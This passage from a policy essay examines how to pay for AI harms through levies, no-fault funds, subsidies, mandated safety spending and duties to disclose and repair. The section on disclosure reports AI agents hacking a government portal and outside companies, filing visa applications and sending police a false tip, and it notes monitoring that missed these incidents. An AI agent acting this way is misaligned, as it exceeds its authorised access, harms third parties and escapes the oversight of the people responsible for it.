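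Oversight costs even less. Faivre and Cen report that Congress provided up to $10 million in 2026 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. That is 2 percent of what the levy would raise.

Unless the law reserves these sums for repair, lawmakers can spend them on something else, as many states did with their tobacco settlements. A levy also has to begin before the damage is done to pay for a quick response. The House tax would apply only to transactions made at least a year after the bill became law, according to PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation.

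### Compensation without proving fault

A levy on AI could pay for a no-fault fund like the American programme that compensates people for vaccine injuries. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares such a fund to a safety net, liability to a stick, and immunity in return for safety measures to a carrot.

Tran, in *Who Foots the Bill?*, proposes a state-backed no-fault fund for people harmed in regulatory sandboxes, where regulators often relax some rules for participating companies. Someone who sues for negligence can often point to a safety rule that the company broke, but not if the regulator has suspended that rule. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) raises the same problem for people who get bad legal advice from an AI system in a sandbox. Tran argues that the state should share responsibility because it sets the terms of the sandbox and encourages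 companies to take part.

This fund would be narrow. The pharmacy customer who bled after mixing warfarin and ibuprofen could claim only if the chain had tested its chatbot in a sandbox. The women in Grok's images could not claim, because xAI released the feature directly to the public. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) proposes a fund that would cover only injuries and deaths but compensate them in full. That fund would help the pharmacy customer but not an illustrator who had lost commissions.

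Under Tran's proposal, claimants would still have to prove causation. The customer would need to show that the chatbot's answer led to her injury, perhaps with her chat record and medical evidence. She wouldn't have to show that a drug check was affordable, or whether the developer or the pharmacy was at fault, which would spare her much of the work of a lawsuit. Harms with many possible causes, such as lost jobs and depression, would still be hard to compensate.

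A fund with a fixed budget also has to limit what it pays. A $500 million levy would cover 1,250 awards a year at $400,000 each, which is about the average in the American vaccine programme. Tran leaves the limits to each country, but the method chosen affects who bears the shortfall. Suppose a fund has $100 million and receives 900 claims for $50,000 and 100 claims for $1 million, a total of $145 million. If it caps every award at $550,000, it can pay all the smaller claims in full, but the people with the worst injuries bear the entire shortfall. If it cuts every award by the same proportion, everyone gets 69 percent of their claim.

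Whether people can still sue is a separate choice. New Zealand has paid for accidental injuries through a public scheme since 1974, and people it covers generally can't sue for compensation. Americans who claimed from the fund for victims of the September 11 attacks gave up most of their rights to sue. Tran's main paper would keep existing liability law alongside the AI fund, but *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (Tran, 2025) leaves open whether the fund should add to lawsuits or replace them.

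Keeping both the fund and the right to sue would give people a quick payment while leaving companies exposed to larger claims. To avoid paying twice for the same loss, the fund could subtract its payment from any later damages. The fund could also pay the customer first and then sue the company, which would help because a fund can afford lawyers and experts.

Governments can set up no-fault schemes quickly when they think the need is urgent. Tran notes that 28 countries had them for vaccine injuries in December 2019, and two years later more than 130 had them for COVID-19 vaccines. The need is less obvious with AI because, as Tran acknowledges, liability has not yet clearly held back innovation. The better argument for an AI fund is that many victims can't get compensation any other way.

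### Would a shared fund make companies less careful?

A company may have less reason to prevent injuries if a fund pays for all of them. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, takes this objection seriously and warns that a state-backed fund could leave the public with the losses while companies keep the profits. Tran considers public money easier to justify where the government is closely involved, as in a regulatory sandbox.

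Evidence from car insurance is mixed on whether no-fault compensation makes people less careful. Beginning in the 1970s, several American states introduced no-fault rules, under which drivers claim from their own insurer after an accident and have less right to sue. Cohen and Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, found that these limits on liability led to more deaths, but a 2001 RAND study by David Loughran found no significant effect on accidents. Drivers have a strong reason to be careful under any rule, because they can be hurt in a crash themselves. An AI company has no such reason to protect strangers, so a no-fault fund might reduce its care more than no-fault rules reduce drivers' care.

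The fund can respond by charging each company according to its record. Suppose ten companies pay for all the harm they cause between them. Each company pays a fraction r of its own harm directly, and they split the rest equally. A company that prevents $1 of harm then saves

r + (1 − r) / 10.

If the companies split everything equally, r is zero and a company saves only 10 cents for each dollar of harm it prevents. A mutual insurer that shares all losses equally has the same weakness. A $3 million precaution that prevents $5 million of harm pays for itself only if the company saves at least 60 cents per dollar, which requires r to be at least 56 percent. A small discount for good behaviour would therefore not be enough to make the precaution worthwhile for the company.

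Like an insurer, a fund would learn little from a company's record if injuries were rare. A developer that causes an average of one serious injury per decade has about a 90 percent chance of causing none in a given year. For a developer that averages two, the chance is about 82 percent, so a fund that looked only at last year's injuries would usually charge them the same. New companies have no record, and the owner of a company with a bad record could close it and start another.

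For rarer harms, the fund could base contributions on inspections and on reports of incidents that nearly injured someone. Tran hopes that companies would report problems more openly if they didn't fear a lawsuit, and that regulators would learn from claims which products were dangerous. But if the fund raised a company's contribution after each report, it would have to charge more for concealed problems than for reported ones, just as regulators would have to do with fines.

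## Should governments subsidise repair or require companies to spend on it?

Instead of taxing AI, a government could subsidise repair, require companies to spend a set amount on safety, or order them to repair the damage they cause. Companies can also volunteer the money. The sums that companies and governments announce can be misleading, because some of the spending might have happened anyway. Economists call spending "additional" if it would not have happened without the policy. It also matters who chooses the projects and whether the money helps people whom AI has already harmed.

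### How much to pay

In the earlier example, a $30 million repair would prevent another $80 million of harm to outsiders, but the company expected to bear only $8 million of that harm. It would make the repair if the government paid at least $22 million of the cost. Taxpayers would then spend $22 million to spare outsiders a $72 million loss, which is a good bargain, although the money would go to the company that did the damage.

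If the government paid more, the accident could become more likely. Preventing all the harm before launch would have cost the company $30 million and saved it $35 million ($20 million in claims and $15 million in lost business). If the company had expected the government to cover the whole repair, it would have expected only $12 million in claims, for the first $120 million of harm. Prevention would then have saved it $27 million, less than it cost.

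In this example the subsidy has to be between $22 million and $27 million. Officials would rarely know the figures that precisely, and the company would have a reason to exaggerate its costs. Subsidies are therefore easier to defend for tools that many victims can use, or for damage that no solvent company is responsible for, than for a repair that one company could afford.

### Four kinds of subsidy

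Software that finds cropped and mirrored copies of intimate images would help thousands of people, but few victims could pay much for it and platforms would gain little by buying it. The best way to subsidise a tool like this depends on how well officials know what they want.

| Subsidy | When it fits | Who loses money if the work fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Nobody knows yet what a solution looks like, or a service needs steady funding | Taxpayers |
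| Tax credit | Profitable companies already do the work and could do more | The company and taxpayers |
| Prize | Officials can test a solution but don't know who can find one | The entrants |
| Purchase commitment | Officials can describe the product, and it lacks only a buyer | The developer |

The British government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which gives grants for research on keeping AI systems under human control. It opened in July 2025 with £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Much of this research probably would not have been funded otherwise, since it has no obvious customer, but it aims to prevent harm rather than repair it. The Revenge Porn Helpline, which the Home Office helps to fund, is closer to repair. A grant suits the helpline because it must pay its caseworkers every month, whether or not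 platforms cooperate.

With a tax credit, companies choose the projects, and the government may pay for work they were already doing. If companies spend $400 million a year on repair tools and a 20 percent credit leads them to spend $500 million, taxpayers pay $100 million for $100 million of additional work. A 20 percent credit on only the increase would cost $20 million. Neither version would help a company like Character.AI, which had no profits to tax, unless the government paid the credit in cash.

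Prizes have already produced repair tools for software. DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a two-year contest for AI systems that find and fix security flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 real flaws. The winning team received $4 million. Because winners receive prize money only after doing the work, DARPA also gave seven small companies $1 million each so that they could afford to compete.

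A purchase commitment gives developers a guaranteed customer before they build a product. For example, a government could promise $50 for every verified removal of an intimate image, up to a million removals. If the software cost $20 million to develop and each removal cost $20, a successful developer would make a $10 million profit. But a developer that saw only a 50 percent chance of success would turn the offer down, because its expected income after running costs would be $15 million, less than the cost of development. The government would have to offer $60 a removal for that developer to break even. It would also have to pay more for difficult cases, or the developer would remove the easiest images and ignore the rest.

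In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that more than 150 million children had been immunised. Some of the vaccines were already far along in development when the donors made their promise, so the money probably did more to expand supply than to spur invention. Image removal would also need money mainly to expand supply, because much of the technology exists and victims need someone to run it for them.

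Taxpayers pay for all four subsidies unless a levy on AI companies covers the cost. Some of the money may also replace private spending, just as deployers in Tsoy's model can cut their own safety training when a developer does more.

### A third of the research budget

Requiring companies to spend their own money would spare taxpayers the cost. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. They asked for a commitment, but a government could make the one-third minimum a legal requirement.

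A government that subsidised repair or required companies to spend on it would first have to decide which work counts. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests is safety work. Training it to follow instructions reliably is arguably safety work too, but companies would do that anyway because customers want it. Research into how a model reaches its answers can reveal hidden faults and help engineers build a stronger model.

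Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on AI research, of which $1 billion is clearly for safety. If it kept its other research at $9 billion, it would have to raise safety spending to $4.5 billion to reach a third of the new total. It could instead move about $2.3 billion from other research to safety without raising its budget. The cheapest option would be to reclassify about $2.3 billion of existing work as safety research without changing the work itself.

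Companies have relabelled spending to satisfy other rules. China once gave large tax cuts to companies whose research spending exceeded a set share of sales. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen et al., 2021) estimated that 24 percent of the research spending these companies reported was really other expenses. An auditor can check that a company paid a researcher or used a computer for a certain number of hours, but deciding whether the work was about safety takes technical knowledge and access to secret projects. People who have both often work for the companies.

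A legal minimum can also lead companies that already spend more to cut back. Since 2014 India has required large companies to spend at least 2 percent of their profits on social causes, or explain why they haven't. *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2018) found that companies below 2 percent increased their spending, while large companies that had been spending more than 2 percent reduced theirs. The most careful AI developer might likewise do less safety work if a law set a minimum.

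OpenAI's best-known spending pledge had similar problems. In July 2023 the company promised a new team working on the control of superhuman AI "20% of the compute we've secured to date", meaning computing power, over four years. The words "to date" fixed the amount in 2023, while the company's total kept growing. If OpenAI had 100 units of annual computing power that year and the total doubled every year, it would use 1,500 units over four years. Reserving 20 of the original 100 units each year would take 80 units, or about 5 percent of that total. If the pledge meant 20 units spread over the whole period, the share would be 1.3 percent.

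The team apparently received much less than the public or its own members expected. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and that it never received close to 20 percent. OpenAI had closed the team that month after both of the team's leaders resigned. Nobody outside the company could check how much the team had received, because OpenAI had neither said how it would count the 20 percent nor published any records.

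A legal requirement could avoid some of these faults by fixing the formula, requiring annual figures, and measuring computing power and staff time, which are harder to disguise than a budget line. But even if a company honestly spent the third, the money would mostly pay for research, and the company would still choose the projects. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors include tools for defending against AI-enabled attacks in their proposed spending, but reserve none of it for people whom AI has already harmed. A legislature that wanted repair would have to set aside a share for it. It could also follow India's example and make companies pay some of the money they fail to spend into public funds, in which case the requirement would work much like a levy.

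### A demand to disclose and repair

A duty to repair would reach victims more directly, because it would start from a particular harm. The White House's Super Intelligence Force demanded something close to this in October, after Anthropic reported that its models had misused government websites. Its leaders said that disclosure and repair were "not optional", and told Anthropic to provide "remediation services" to the organisations affected and any Americans it had harmed (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

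The demand has little legal force of its own. An American agency generally needs authority from Congress to create a binding rule, and the task force only issued a statement. Its leaders pointed to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, but CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) describes it as a set of voluntary standards. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and did not discuss new laws or rules. The task force has until about 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology, and one of its members is still building the system companies would use to report incidents.

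The government has indirect power over developers. The head of the FTC, which can sue companies for deceiving the public, helps lead the task force. Federal agencies also buy AI. Eastland reports that Trump has said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. A company might follow the task force's statement for any of these reasons, but a victim could not enforce it in court.

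California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It defines these incidents mainly as deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it would exclude most of what Anthropic reported in October. The law also doesn't require companies to repair anything.

### How long disclosure took

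OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia that one of its AI agents had hacked a government statistics portal, and for most of that time the company apparently didn't know. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that a minister released to parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent running without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then hacked the portal, which is run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI's security team reviewed billions of past agent runs and had recorded the incident by 12 August, but did not email Services Australia until 10 September.

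OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or personal information. The company offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but Services Australia's own staff investigated the flaw and began securing the system, so taxpayers paid for at least part of the repair.

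A reporting deadline could have shortened the delay. European data protection law requires companies to report a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. Under a similar deadline for AI incidents, running from 12 August at the latest, Services Australia would have been told by 15 August, 26 days before the email. The deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI had not yet found the breach in its records.

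Anthropic's incidents also surfaced late. On 30 July, the company said that AI systems it was testing had hacked three outside companies earlier in the year without anyone noticing (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic had found the three cases by scanning about 141,000 test records, but the scan missed a separate batch. The company found that batch in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation investigating the incidents. A search of it revealed a fourth break-in, from January, according to SecurityWeek.

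More cases emerged in October. One Anthropic model had submitted 19 of the visa applications in August and one in May. Another, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder on 18 July, 83 days before Anthropic made it public. Anthropic had told the model to make up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The instructions banned logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring can catch such behaviour.

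The State Department did not process any of the visa applications, and the police system had flagged the tip as spam, so there was little to repair. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Philadelphia police still objected to the delay and pointed out that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families". When an agent does more damage, the victim may need the developer's records to find out what the agent changed. Without them, the victim can't be sure that a repair is complete.

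### Would a duty encourage concealment?

Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $10 million in repairs and bad publicity. If the company hid the incident, it would pay that $10 million only if the incident were discovered. With a 25 percent chance of discovery, hiding it would cost $2.5 million on average. To make reporting cheaper, the government would have to add a penalty of more than $30 million for concealment. If the chance of discovery were 80 percent, a penalty of just over $2.5 million would be enough. The October statement specifies no penalty amount, so on its own it gives a company that thinks only about money a reason to hide incidents.

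Companies may also keep quiet even when they have no duty to repair. Nolan (2026) reports that unnamed OpenAI employees said they had known about the German wiki incident for weeks before the company confirmed it. Anthropic came forward in October, before the task force made its demand, so the demand can't have prompted it to do so, though the September accord may have encouraged it.

A law with real penalties doesn't prevent all concealment either. In 2016 the ride-hailing company Uber paid hackers $100,000 to keep quiet after they stole data on 57 million people, even though state laws required companies to report such breaches. The breach became public a year later. Uber paid $148 million to settle with the states, and in 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing an FTC investigation. The conviction probably made other executives more cautious, since a company can't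 take on the risk of prison for them.

A company may also not know what its AI agents have done. If it has to report only the incidents it knows about, it has a reason not to search its records, or not to keep them. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar asked Anthropic again whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for checking the logs. Anthropic's first reply had not answered the question. To work, a law would have to require companies to keep such logs, search them regularly and let outsiders check a sample.

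Most of the spending the duty produced would then be spending the company would not otherwise have done, at least for harm to people who are not its customers. To keep the company from choosing the cheapest repair, the law could let the victim or a regulator decide when the work was finished. The duty would still help only people whose harm someone could trace. The task force's wording also leaves it unclear whether foreigners are covered. It covers "affected entities", which could include Services Australia, but the only individuals it mentions are Americans.

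### OpenAI's billion dollars

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI committed $1 billion to help organisations that provide essential services defend themselves against cyberattacks. The money goes mainly to subsidised use of Daybreak, OpenAI's own cybersecurity models and products, along with training and technical support. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), the company wants recipients to use the subsidy within six months. It prioritises organisations with small security budgets, such as water utilities, local governments, community banks and charities.

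Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes the billion as credit toward OpenAI's products, so its cost to OpenAI depends on how much the company spends to run them. If supplying a dollar's worth of access costs 30 cents, the credit costs OpenAI $300 million. If recipients would have bought a fifth of the access anyway, the additional access is worth $800 million at OpenAI's prices. The credit is worth less to a small utility that needs a new employee or equipment more than software, because the utility can't spend it on either.

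The programme could still do a lot of good. Many water utilities can't afford advanced security tools, and finding a flaw before an attacker does is much cheaper than restoring a water supply. But OpenAI chose the remedy as well as the recipients, and a utility that builds its procedures around Daybreak may have to start paying when the credit runs out. OpenAI also had its reputation to think about. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), it made the pledge while preparing to sell shares to the public and after one of its agents breached Hugging Face during a test in July.

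Nearly all of this spending is for prevention. The closest to repair is an earlier offer of up to $1 million in free credits and technical help for states and utilities affected by attacks on American water systems. OpenAI says the recipients used this help to find flaws and develop fixes without interrupting the water supply. The billion dollars includes no fund for organisations that OpenAI's own agents have broken into.

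### What the OpenAI Foundation gives

The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, has enough wealth to pay for repair on a large scale. It held assets worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than any other American charity, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). About $140.2 billion of that was equity in OpenAI, and the rest was rights to more shares. In 2025 the foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, or 25 cents for every $1,000 of its year-end assets.

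That comparison is a little harsh, because the foundation had only about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025 and received its present stake when OpenAI restructured that October. Its giving has since grown quickly. By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The approved grants equal only 0.6 percent of its assets. The OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation, but if it were, American law would generally require it to pay out about 5 percent of its assets a year, or more than $8 billion. In October 2025 it announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience, with no deadline. Approving that much at the recent pace would take almost 17 years.

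The foundation gives its grant recipients more freedom than OpenAI gives users of its credits. In October 2026 it awarded $50 million to 163 American charities, including legal aid groups, arts organisations and local newsrooms, or about $307,000 each on average. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) says the grants are unrestricted and recipients can use any company's AI products or none. Some of this work may offset damage from AI, since a local newsroom adds reliable reporting to a web full of machine-written text. But the foundation chose recipients for what they could do with AI, and did not require them to show that AI had harmed them or the people they serve.

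One of the OpenAI Foundation's three main programmes, AI Resilience, supports technical ways to reduce AI's risks. The foundation's board could use it to pay for an image removal service or help hacked organisations recover, but people harmed by OpenAI's products have no right to any of the money. Most of the foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's share price, which would probably fall if one of its models caused a disaster, so the foundation could have much less to give when victims most needed help. It could reduce that risk by selling some shares now and putting the cash into an independent fund with written rules on who can claim.
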